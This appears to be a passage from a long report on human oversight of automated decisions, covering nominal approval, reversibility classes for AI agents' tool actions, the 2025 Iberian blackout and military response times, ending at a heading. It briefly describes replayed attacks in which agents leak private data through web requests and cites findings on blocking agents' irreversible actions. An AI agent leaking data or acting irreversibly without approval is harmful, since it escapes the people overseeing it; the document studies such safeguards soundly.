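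In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors lose skill after they start working with AI. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI tool that helps doctors spot polyps during a colonoscopy, but the doctors still did some procedures without it. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the tool was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The comparison covered 1,443 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

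The drop is large enough to matter to patients, but an observational study cannot establish that the AI caused it. No comparable group of doctors worked without AI throughout, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed. For example, the centres' workload rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more adenomas even if their skills had not declined. The study also covers only a few months, too short a time to tell whether the effect would grow or fade.

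If skills do decline, people will probably make more mistakes and need more time to understand a problem, though the Polish study measured detection, not speed. They may also defer more to the machine, since the more experienced experts in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment relied less on the AI. Airlines partly address this by encouraging pilots to fly by hand occasionally. A hospital could similarly reserve some procedures for doctors working without AI, but the patients in those procedures would lose the tool's help.

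### The case for removing nominal approval

If an approver can't judge the decisions they approve, the organisation might do better to drop the approval. The approval delays every action, including the correct ones, and catches few errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts that organisations will drop it anyway where machines work fast enough. For example, if software can repair a security flaw in seconds, waiting for a person to approve the repair becomes a bottleneck.

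Nominal approval also shifts blame onto the approver. In a 2019 paper quoted in the Straits Times column, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this position the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Elish argued that a person in a highly automated system may similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails, whether or not anybody intended this. Gaube and colleagues also warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no power to prevent it. This is unfair to the approver, and it can keep the system dangerous because whoever decided that one person should approve 100 decisions an hour escapes the blame and has little reason to change the number.

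Another objection is that nominal approval reassures people who would otherwise take precautions. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase "human in the loop" suggests a safety that today's dominant AI decision systems do not justify. An engineer who believes that a person checks every payment may see no need for an automatic cap on payments. Under the standard that chemical plants apply to alarms, nominal approval would not count as a safeguard, so the engineer would have to build the cap.

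### Reasons to keep the approver

Even a hurried approver catches some errors. If one decision in 100 is wrong, and an approver who handles 100 an hour notices 5% of the wrong ones, the approver prevents one error every 20 hours. That is well worth the approver's time if the error would have killed someone, but not if it would have sent a parcel to the wrong address.

The same approver will also reject some correct decisions. If this happens to one correct decision in 500, the approver blocks about four correct decisions for every error they stop. That may well be worthwhile if it means holding up four legitimate payments to stop one large fraud, but probably isn't if it means blocking four necessary emergency shutdowns to prevent one needless shutdown. Whether occasionally catching an error justifies having an approver therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and an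 organisation can estimate that only if it records both.

Accountability is another reason to keep a human signature. If nobody signs, an organisation may claim that the computer made the decision and no one is to blame. This is a good argument for naming a responsible person, but a weak one for naming the person who had 36 seconds to decide. The manager who set the workload, or who chose what the system may do without approval, had more time to think and more influence over the result.

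An organisation can often change the approver's job so that they check fewer decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends individual approval only for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people, with lighter monitoring of the rest. If that cut the hypothetical caseload from 100 an hour to 20, the approver would have the three minutes that each check takes. But the organisation would have to sort the decisions well, because the approver would no longer have a chance to catch errors in the other 80.

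Organisations can also redesign what the approver sees. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) mentions *cognitive forcing functions*, interface features that prompt people to think before they accept an AI's recommendation. For instance, the screen might withhold the recommendation until the approver has entered their own judgement. These features take time, so adding them without reducing the caseload may only give the approver more to click through. Telling people to be more careful is less promising. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found automation bias in experts as well as novices and reported that training does little to correct it.

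An organisation can test whether reducing approvers' workload and improving their screens has worked. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes recording how long approvals take and how often approvers edit or reject a proposal. These figures are hard to interpret alone, since an approver who rejects almost nothing may be careless or may be supervising a very accurate system. The paper therefore also suggests planting proposals that look harmless but contain a serious error, and blocking them before they can take effect. If approvers still miss most of the planted errors after these changes, they are approving in name only.

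When a physical deadline gives people less time than they need to understand a decision, human approval won't work even with a lighter caseload or a better screen design. Removing the approval step then reduces protection only slightly, provided people have already set sound limits on the system. But it may make Bainbridge's problem worse, because someone who no longer approves anything gets even less practice for when the automation fails.

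## What can be undone after an automated act

A person who misses the chance to stop an act may still be able to undo it. *Restoration* means returning everything that matters to its earlier state. *Compensation* means making up for a harm that nobody can reverse, usually with money. An act is *irreversible* if restoration is impossible, although some researchers use the word only for acts that nobody can compensate for either.

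The intervention window can close well after the act. If a deleted file stays in a recycle bin for 30 days, its owner has 30 days to restore it. The window can also close before the act. Suppose an agency wrongly tells a tenant that her benefit will stop next month, and she gives up her flat to avoid falling into debt. The agency can still correct the error before the benefit stops, but she has already lost the flat.

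An organisation can also formally reverse a decision without undoing its consequences. Shi and DiFranzo point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) that a team can roll back an AI agent's changes to its software while a message the agent sent stays public. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which concerns agents that operate other programs through their screens, proposes a rollback window that marks the steps it cannot undo, so that users don't assume everything has been restored.

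The 1990 database paper *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* treats an ordinary undo as one end of a range of recovery methods. At the other end are follow-up transactions written for a particular application, which may leave the database in a new state but keep the work that others have since built on the original transaction.

Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, use "reversible" in another sense, to mean that a supervisor can take an ability away from a group of AI agents and keep it away. For example, a supervisor who closes a region to a delivery fleet reverses the fleet's ability to deliver there, but does not bring back the parcels already delivered.

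### Five classes of act

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions AI agents take through tools, such as editing a file or sending an email, by what recovery would require. The classes apply only when the tool works as intended.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing has changed | Reading from a database | Act freely |
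| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state | Editing a private file that has a saved copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step that reaches an acceptable state at a limited, knowable cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to a system | Ask every time |
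| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Sending a message to outsiders | Never act without approval |

If an act has several effects, the hardest to reverse determines its class. An act the classification software does not recognise counts as R4.

Exact restoration, which R1 demands, has three requirements:

1. Someone recorded the earlier state in full before the act, or an accessible version history holds it.
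2. Whoever is responsible for the act already has the authority to put that state back, without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Meeting one requirement does not guarantee the others. A bank statement fully records a mistaken payment, but the payer cannot take the money back alone. The third requirement can fail at any time after the act. If an agent enters a wrong price in an online shop, the shop can restore the old price cleanly only until a customer sees the wrong one.

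### When restoring a file erases later work

Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when a colleague changes a file after an agent edits it but before the agent's edit is undone. They compared three recovery methods on four versions of a test file. The first restored the whole saved copy, which removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's later work every time. The second restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third tried to remove only the agent's edit. It succeeded when the colleague had changed a different paragraph, but when both had changed the same line, it left the file for a person to sort out.

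The same problem occurred in a database. An agent created a table, and another user added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action also destroyed the user's row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so comparing it with its starting state would not have revealed the loss.

These were small scripted tests, chosen to expose weak points, so they don't show how often recovery destroys work in practice. But they do show that a saved copy isn't always enough to undo an act. A clean restoration can become impossible as soon as the next person edits the file, which will usually happen sooner in a shared document than in a private one.

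Recovery also depends on details an approver is unlikely to know. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a browser tab, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three browsers lost text in a richer editor.

### Disagreement about the classes

Waghmare and Sufi also compiled a registry that assigns a class to each of 536 tools. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 and rated 148 of them. Of those ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 put the tool in a class that is harder to undo than the registry's, and six put it in an easier one.

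This is weak agreement, especially as the reviewer, Sufi, co-wrote the paper and, for 139 of the tools, approved ratings that an AI had proposed. The 51% is not an error rate for the whole registry, because the sample deliberately included every tool in R1 and R2, where the disagreement was worst. If each class were weighted by its actual share of the registry, agreement would be about 74%, mostly because many tools only read data.

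The disagreement about R1 matters most for human approval, because R1 is the class of changes that agents may make without asking. Of the 31 tools listed as restorable in the registry, Sufi agreed on one and rated the other 30 as harder to undo. Part of the dispute is about definitions, such as whether a possible notification to an outsider counts as an effect, but even R1's designers could not apply the class consistently.

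### A classification built around the user

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts acts into four classes: those that change nothing, those that can be reversed exactly, those that a follow-up can make acceptable, and those that are irreversible. The paper is about how an agent should adapt when its user changes their mind halfway through a job, so a follow-up is good enough if the result fits the user's new instructions.

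The two schemes therefore classify some acts very differently. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi class a message to outsiders as irreversible. Zhai and colleagues also treat creating a file as reversible because the agent can delete it, even if someone else has since written in it. They have no equivalent of R3, so an act that only another person can undo must count as either compensable or irreversible. Their classes may be adequate when an act affects only the user, but Waghmare and Sufi's are better suited to decisions about other people, who never agreed that a correction would be good enough.

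Zhai and colleagues also argue that once an agent has acted, better planning cannot remove the burden of compensating for the act. This follows directly from their definitions, but it matters in practice because designers can make more acts reversible by adding a cancel function to a tool or leaving the irreversible steps until the end of a job.

### Three hard cases

If an agent sends a message to the wrong person, deleting it after they have read it does not erase what they learned. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time if it arrives before the reader sets off, but it cannot make an employer forget an employee's diagnosis. Waghmare and Sufi's rule puts both messages in R4, and Zhai and colleagues' example suggests that both are compensable. Neither classification separates the two messages, because they differ in what the reader can do with the information.

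In another case, an agency stops a benefit by mistake, the landlord evicts the claimant, and the agency later repays the money in full. The agency had full records and the authority to pay, but someone outside the agency had already acted. If a new tenant has moved in, giving the flat back would mean evicting them, much as restoring the old file erased the colleague's work. The repayment doesn't fully compensate for the lost home either, because it doesn't cover the cost of moving or a child's change of school.

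Finally, suppose trading software mistakenly sells 1,000 shares at £50, and the owner buys them back at £53. The owner has the same number of shares but £3,000 less. Money can make up for almost all of this loss, because the loss is money, but someone else has to pay it. The sale doesn't fit R2 easily, since a share price has no upper limit and nobody could have known the cost beforehand. Unless the exchange cancels the trade, that cost depends on how quickly someone notices the mistake. If prices move at random, the typical price change grows with the square root of the delay, so a delay four times as long roughly doubles it.

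### Acting first and correcting later

Some designers let software act alone as long as people can undo its mistakes. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security system that can cut off a suspicious user's session on its own but needs a person's approval to wipe data. The system must also prepare a script to reverse each measure it proposes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats reversibility as the most important criterion for deciding whether to automate an act, because it "converts an error into a cost".

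An organisation can compare the staff time needed to undo mistakes with the time needed to approve every act in advance. Suppose a bank's software blocks 1,000 payment cards a day on suspicion of fraud, and 10 of the blocks are wrong. If each check takes three minutes, approving every block would take 50 hours of staff time a day. If lifting a wrong block takes one minute, correcting the mistakes would take 10 minutes. Waiting for approval would also give fraudsters more time to spend.

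Some evidence suggests that people can supervise agents without approving every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced approval with active monitoring, although the figures do not show whether they interrupted in time.

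Anthropic also found that only 0.8% of about a million actions by agents built on its models appeared irreversible. This suggests that people could reserve their approval for a small minority of actions. But an AI model made these judgements, looking at each action in isolation. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible and they occur independently, a job of 100 actions has a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action.

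### Severity, accumulation and undiscovered errors

The calculation for the bank leaves out what happens to customers before someone lifts the block. A fuller version is:

cost of an error = (harm per hour × hours until someone undoes it) + cost of undoing it + harm that remains

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* classifies blocking a card as only partially reversible, because unblocking it does not undo what happened in the meantime. For example, a traveller whose card stops working may have to spend the night at a station.

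An act that is easy to undo can still do severe harm in the meantime. *SENTINEL-RL* gives the example of isolating a network's only DNS server, the machine that computers use to find each other by name. Reconnecting it may be simple, but until then much of the network may be unusable. The system therefore tests each measure on a simulated copy of the network first. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a method for testing agents, scores reversibility separately from how severe a harm is and how many people or systems an act affects. Waghmare and Sufi also reject using their classes as a substitute for judging severity.

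Irreversibility alone is a poor reason to block an automated action, because people often want irreversible things done. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested software that blocks an AI agent's action when it can't find a reliable enough way to undo it. In simulated customer service, the software improved agents' task scores in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and industry. One model's score on retail tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the blocks may have had benefits that the test missed.

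Small errors can also add up. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that harm can build up over many decisions without any single event revealing it. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 language models pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting a ledger by category and merging it again. The three best models kept about 95% of the content after two edits but only about 75% after 20. Newer models may do better. Restoring a saved copy would have recovered the original exactly, but in a real job it would also have discarded any useful work done since. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) warns that later steps build on an agent's early mistakes.

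Some acts can be harmless alone but do damage in sequence. Fetching a web page changes nothing, but an agent that has just read private data can leak it in the request. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded attacks on agents and could identify the harmful act in 29 of them. Requiring approval for every act that changes something would have paused 18 of these acts. A rule that also tracked what the agent had already read would have paused all 29, with only nine more approval requests across 1,209 ordinary runs. It would have paused the additional 11 only because it treated web requests as possible leaks.

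Errors that nobody discovers are the hardest problem for the policy of correcting later. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, describes how the software company Dayos handles internal IT requests. An agent handles 60% of them without an engineer, including password resets and access requests, because Dayos considers these actions fully reversible. The user confirms the result, and a reviewer later audits a sample. But someone who gets access to the wrong files may have no reason to complain, and may have copied them before any audit. Withdrawing the access does not retrieve the copies, which is a good reason to put access changes in R3, as Waghmare and Sufi do.

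People affected by an agent's mistake often have no obvious way to report it. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. They found that 40 gave clear information about the tools agents use, two about recovery, and one about how to challenge an action. Companies may have other, unpublished procedures.

Waghmare and Sufi's rule requires notice after a restorable act, but even that notice may not reveal a mistake in time to fix it. If hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, the employer could reverse the rejection in seconds. But a recruiter who has never read the application will not spot the mistake from a notice, and the applicant may spot it only after someone else has the job.

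## Power grids: automatic protection in seconds, operators in minutes

A power grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, because the wires store almost no energy. The balance affects the *frequency*, the number of cycles the alternating current completes per second. It should be close to 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. Generators in conventional power stations spin in step with the current. When customers draw more power than the plants supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, and it rises when customers draw less.

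*Voltage* is the electrical pressure that drives current through the lines. Frequency is nearly the same across a whole interconnected grid, but voltage differs from place to place. Operators control voltage mainly through *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between generators, lines and equipment without doing useful work. A surplus of reactive power raises the voltage and a shortage lowers it. Long lines that carry little power produce a surplus, which generators and *shunt reactors* can absorb. Shunt reactors are large coils that operators connect when the voltage is too high and disconnect when it is too low.

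Frequency or voltage that strays too far from normal can damage equipment, so generators and lines disconnect automatically. In a *cascading failure*, each disconnection worsens conditions for the equipment still running, causing more of it to disconnect.

### Layers of response

Grids respond to trouble in layers, and people work only in the slowest two.

| Layer | What it does | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
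| Protective relays | Disconnect a faulty line or an endangered machine | About a tenth of a second |
| Automatic load shedding | Cuts off blocks of customers when frequency falls below a set level | Under a second once the frequency reaches that level |
| Generator response | Raises or lowers a plant's output as the frequency changes | Seconds, up to about 30 |
| Automatic generation control | A central computer sends plants new output targets to restore the frequency | Minutes |
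| Operators | Switch lines and reactors, call up plants, order power cuts | Minutes to an hour or more |
| Planning the day before | Decides which plants will run and which lines will be in service | Hours |

Load shedding is fast, but it is a last resort. In continental Europe it starts when the generators' own response has failed to keep the grid's frequency from falling to 49 Hz.

Planners try to arrange the grid so that it keeps working after losing any single line or generator, a rule known as N-1. This gives operators time after one loss to rearrange the grid so that it could survive another.

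In North America, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) limits how long operators may take to respond to such problems. Under its standard BAL-002, operators who lose a large generator normally have 15 minutes to restore the balance between supply and demand. Under TOP-001, they must not exceed the most critical transmission limits, those that could start cascading failures if exceeded, for longer than a period set for each limit, at most 30 minutes. They must also reassess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. These deadlines are safe only if the grid can physically survive that long, and the Iberian grid went from normal voltage to total collapse in less than 90 seconds.

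### Spain and Portugal on the morning of 28 April 2025

The blackout cut power to more than 50 million people, and parts of Spain were without it for as long as 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found that a combination of weaknesses in how Spain controlled voltage caused the blackout.

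One warning came on 22 April, when voltage in south-western Spain rose by about 20 kilovolts (kV) in under two minutes and protective devices disconnected some grid users. This account comes from the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies with an interest in who gets the blame, paid for the review.

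Another sign came on the morning of the blackout, when the voltage rose by about 30 kV at some substations between 11:04 and 11:09, and transformers that feed the railways disconnected at two of them. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own account, calls this a possible prelude to what happened later, but also states that at noon there was no sign that could have predicted the events that followed.

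At 12:03, power and voltage began to swing about every 1.6 seconds, with voltage moving by as much as 30 kV in the worst places. According to the Spanish government's 2025 report, the operators agreed with France to reduce exports, connected five spare lines and held the flow constant on a direct-current link between the two countries. They also disconnected four shunt reactors because the swings pulled the voltage below 390 kV at times. The oscillation died out after nearly five minutes.

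The oscillation returned at 12:16, and a slower one, with a swing about every five seconds, followed at 12:19. The operators reduced exports again, connected two more lines and disconnected four more reactors. The second oscillation also stopped, but the grid's lines now carried less power and so produced more surplus reactive power, and fewer reactors were connected to absorb it.

ENTSO-E's panel concluded that the measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage. EPRI doubts that they damped the oscillations, because the oscillations kept coming back and its own estimates showed almost no damping while they lasted. Whether or not the measures worked, the operators made overvoltage more likely by using them.

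The voltage began to rise at 12:22. Operators reconnected five shunt reactors between 12:26 and 12:28 and looked for a power station in the south to help control the voltage, but the quickest needed 90 minutes to start. At 12:30 the voltage on the main network was within the Spanish limits. The government's report describes it as falling at that point, while Red Eléctrica describes a continued upward trend.

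### The last 84 seconds

The sequence below combines the timings in ENTSO-E's briefing and Power Magazine's summary of the final report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb across the network |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts (MW) of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants producing 727 MW disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW starts to disconnect in five provinces |
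| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

The voltage began to climb as large solar and wind plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in proportion to the power they produced, regardless of the voltage. As their output fell, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose. Each plant that then disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power altogether, which raised the voltage further for the plants still connected.

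Other automatic equipment was too slow or was built for a different emergency. Transformers can adjust voltage by changing their settings, but EPRI puts the usual delay before the first step at 10 to 60 seconds, and Bialek (2026) explains that engineers include such delays to prevent needless operations. Load shedding worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of generation. Cutting off customers helps when frequency is falling, but it also takes load off the lines, which tends to raise a voltage that is already too high.

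More *inertia*, the resistance to frequency changes that heavy spinning machines provide, would not have given the operators enough time either. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronization with the rest of the European grid even with much higher inertia.

During the collapse, voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal level for 16 seconds. That was too brief to count as a violation on the scale that European operators use to classify incidents, which counts high voltage only after 30 seconds. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)*, a post on the blog gruizlegal (2026), reproduces the relevant section of the final report.

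### When the window closed

Once the voltage started to climb at 12:32:00, operators had 57 seconds before the first large disconnection. About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at that point, and ENTSO-E's panel found that operators could not connect the rest in time because they had to switch each reactor by hand. When voltage had begun rising earlier, at 12:22, the first reconnection came four minutes later. At that pace, operators would have had to decide by about 12:28 to have more reactors connected before the 12:32 climb began.

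The operators connected the last of the five reactors just then. They had a defensible reason to stop there. The voltage was within limits, and two oscillations in the previous half hour had pulled it too low, so connecting more reactors would have been risky if a third oscillation had followed.

According to pv magazine, the final report found that operators also had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. Seeing that gap might have changed their minds. Some conventional plants were absorbing less reactive power than the rules required. Red Eléctrica puts much of the blame on these plants, arguing that they were responsible for correcting voltage swings and that its own equipment cannot follow fast changes.

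Other remedies had to begin much earlier. A gas plant that takes 90 minutes to start would have needed the order by about 11:00, before the railway transformers disconnected. The best chance to act may have been the night before, when one of two generators scheduled to control voltage in the south-west became unavailable. EPRI notes that Red Eléctrica did not schedule a replacement. Fewer large plants were controlling voltage on 28 April than on any earlier day that year.

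Hydroelectric plants start much faster than gas plants, and EPRI notes that no public report explains why operators didn't call on them after the oscillations began. If some were available, operators may have been able to add voltage control until a few minutes before the collapse. In recorded phone calls that EPRI reviewed, the operators cited the market's merit order, which ranks plants by price, as an obstacle to getting more generation in the south. The deadline they missed was therefore partly set by market rules, and a rule that clearly let them override the market could have given them more options.

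More staff at 12:32 would have made little difference. Only the planners on 27 April and the control room staff the next morning could have prevented the blackout, and neither group knew how long they had to act.

### Ohio in 2003 and Texas in 2021

Operators had far more time in the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which also affected about 50 million people. According to the American and Canadian governments' task force in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), alarm software failed at 14:14 in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. Nobody there noticed, because a screen also shows no new alarms when the grid is running normally.

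FirstEnergy's first major line failed at 15:05 when it sagged into a tree, followed by a second at 15:32 and a third at 15:41. Neighbouring operators had been phoning about odd readings, but FirstEnergy's staff had no matching alarms and did not understand the situation until about 15:45. By then, according to the task force, only cutting off at least 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron might have averted the blackout, and it may already have been too late. Nobody ordered the cut, and another major line failed just before 16:06. The cascade then spread across the north-east within minutes.

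Operators had about 40 minutes to act after losing the first line. Detecting the problem took nearly all of that time, so their skill at the later steps hardly affected the time margin. A working alarm would probably have left them enough time to find the problem and cut demand.

In Texas on 15 February 2021, operators had only a few minutes to act but knew what was wrong. Extreme cold had shut down power stations and gas supplies while demand for heating rose sharply. According to the joint report by NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, published that November, the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz at 1:51 a.m. Many generators had relays set to disconnect after nine minutes below that level, and losing them would probably have brought down the whole Texas grid.

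The operators had already ordered utilities to cut off some customers, and they now ordered more cuts. The frequency recovered after 4 minutes and 23 seconds, with a little over half of the nine minutes left. It had fallen as low as 59.302 Hz, just above the 59.3 Hz at which automatic load shedding would have started.

People could act in time here because they could see from a single number how bad things were, they had one obvious remedy and the authority to use it, and utilities could carry it out remotely within minutes. None of this was true in Spain at 12:32, when the voltage was rising in many places at once and the right response differed from place to place.

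The Texas intervention saved the grid, but more than 4.5 million people lost power, many of them for days, and at least 210 died during the storm. Once the cold arrived, operators had to choose between a large harm and a larger one. To avoid both, owners would have had to protect their plants against the cold beforehand.

### What AI does in control rooms

Operators have long used software to judge risks. *Contingency analysis*, for example, simulates the loss of each important line or generator and lists the losses the grid would not survive. EPRI notes that such tools typically run every 5, 10 or 15 minutes. Spanish operators carried out more than 100 manual switching actions on the morning of the blackout, so the grid could change several times between analyses, and operators might then be relying on outdated results.

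Control rooms have mostly adopted AI as another source of advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations*, a white paper NERC published in November 2024, treats the technology mainly as support for operators, who would still make the decisions. Forecasting is the most established use. Britain's grid operator, for instance, uses machine learning to predict solar output over the next few hours. Better forecasts give operators more time to act because they can see a shortage coming sooner.

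Other systems sort through information or options. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a pilot of Genie, generative AI software that reads the equipment outage reports that engineers had been searching by hand. The Dutch grid operator TenneT has developed GridOptions, which searches for ways to relieve overloaded lines by rerouting power and gives planners several to choose from. It works on the next day's grid, so planners have time to examine the options properly.

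Researchers have also built systems that choose the actions themselves. In *Learning to Run a Power Network*, a series of competitions organised by the French grid operator RTE, AI agents run a simulated grid. One edition required agents to warn a human operator before losing control and to name the part of the grid at risk. Agents had a limited "attention budget", so they could not get a good score by warning constantly.

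In China, Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020) connected a learning system for voltage control to a real control centre in Jiangsu province. The system could choose an action in under a second, but it received data from the control centre only every five minutes, which limited how quickly it could respond to a change on the grid. The whole Iberian collapse would have fitted between two of its readings.

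### A recommendation and a confirmation

An invented example shows where the time goes when software recommends and a person confirms. Suppose a control room has a program that advises on shunt reactors:

1. The program notices that the voltage is rising at several substations and works out where it will exceed the limit (5 seconds).
2. It simulates connecting each available reactor, rejects any that would pull the voltage too low elsewhere, and ranks the others (10 seconds).
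3. The operator reads the top three options, with the predicted voltage for each and for doing nothing, and checks them against what the program may not know, such as a repair crew at one of the substations (45 seconds).
4. The operator confirms one. The program checks that the grid has not changed in the meantime, then sends the command, and the reactor connects (10 seconds).
5. Both the program and the operator check that the voltage has responded.

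The reactor connects 70 seconds after the rise begins. If the program had detected the rise that began at 12:22 on 28 April, the first reactor could have connected less than a minute and a half later, instead of at 12:26. For the rise at 12:32:00, the reactor would have connected at 12:33:10, 13 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected.

The operator would have had to decide in under 32 seconds to get ahead of that first disconnection, and one reactor might not have been enough. An operator who learns to confirm that quickly is probably not checking much. The same tool therefore allows real human judgement in a slow emergency but only nominal approval in a fast one. The EU AI Act's oversight duty, which covers AI used as a safety component in electricity supply, will be much easier to meet in a slow emergency.

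People lose skill when they approve a machine's work, and this matters here too because the machine's recommendations are most likely to be wrong on a day like 28 April.

### Acting faster and making mistakes faster

ENTSO-E's panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors, Power Magazine reports. EPRI notes that France already switches about half of its shunt reactors and similar equipment automatically. In Sweden in 2022, 35 such devices switched in quick succession during a seven-second fault, helping to prevent a collapse. According to Bialek, Spain has begun to authorise renewable plants to control voltage, so that they can respond to a voltage rise without waiting for a person to act.

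But automatic protection also spread the blackout. The panel found that some plants in Spain were set to disconnect at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief peak to pass. Each relay protected its own plant but worsened conditions for the others. Similarly, in 2003, relays meant to detect short circuits disconnected lines that were merely overloaded. In both blackouts, the devices acted too quickly for operators to overrule them.

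Whether to remove the human step therefore depends partly on what a wrong action would do. A reactor connected by mistake lowers the voltage for a while, but the controller can usually disconnect it quickly, so reactors are good candidates for automatic control. A generator disconnected by mistake may take hours to return, and cutting off customers by mistake can harm people immediately. Starting a power station is a poor candidate for automation because it takes so long that a minute of human thought makes almost no difference.

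Even a simple controller needs careful settings. One that reacted instantly would have connected and disconnected reactors with every swing of that morning's oscillations. A ten-second delay would cover two full swings of the slower oscillation. At the Olmedilla substation, the voltage climbed from 413 to 428 kV in the 57 seconds before the first large disconnection. If the voltage rose steadily, it passed 420 kV, the upper limit in most of Europe, after about 27 seconds. A controller with that threshold and a ten-second delay would have acted about 20 seconds before the disconnection. With the threshold at Spain's limit of 435 kV, it would not have acted before the cascade began.

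Neither setting would have worked for the Granada transformer. Modern Power Systems reports that the voltage on its 400 kV side was only 417.9 kV when the transformer disconnected, because the excess was on the lower-voltage side. A controller or a person monitoring the main network at that spot would have detected no problem.

An AI controller could in principle monitor the whole network and detect a dangerous pattern before any single reading crossed a threshold. But it would be harder to test than a threshold and a timer, and if many substations used the same model, they could all make the same error at once. Like Wiener's war machine, it would also have had to train on simulations, because Europe had never before had a blackout from this kind of overvoltage cascade. In Spain, the disconnection of rooftop solar panels probably helped to drive the voltage up, but some grid operators' models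 leave these panels out or assume they never disconnect. A controller trained on such a model would have predicted a slower rise in voltage than actually occurred.

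## Military decisions: vetoes in seconds and targets approved at speed

Armed forces automate decisions partly for the same reason as grid engineers, because some threats arrive faster than people can respond. But nobody can reverse a mistaken shot, and an enemy will try to shorten the time that people have to think. Military tasks also differ enormously in how long they leave for a person to step in:

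| Task | Typical time | What sets the deadline | What a person can do in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping incoming munitions | Milliseconds to seconds | The munition is already in flight | Almost nothing, beyond having switched the defence on |
| Air defence against aircraft | Seconds to minutes | The aircraft's speed and distance | Approve or veto a shot |
| Planned targeting | Hours or days | Mostly the commander's choice | Check the intelligence behind the target |

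### Incoming munitions

Active protection systems such as Trophy and Iron Fist defend armoured vehicles by destroying rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles in flight. They do this within milliseconds, as the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik notes in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*. Systems that protect bases intercept rockets and mortar shells within seconds of detecting them on radar.

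A grenade fired from 100 metres away at 200 metres a second arrives in half a second, which is shorter than even the fastest average response time in the driver studies. The vehicle's crew therefore cannot approve or veto the interception. They can only decide beforehand whether to switch the system on, for example while their own infantry are walking alongside. Since a grenade carries no people, a false alarm mostly wastes an interceptor, although fragments can injure people nearby.

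This works only if the target is a munition. The Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has to handle both missiles and aircraft in the same airspace, and it has sometimes misidentified one as the other.

### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

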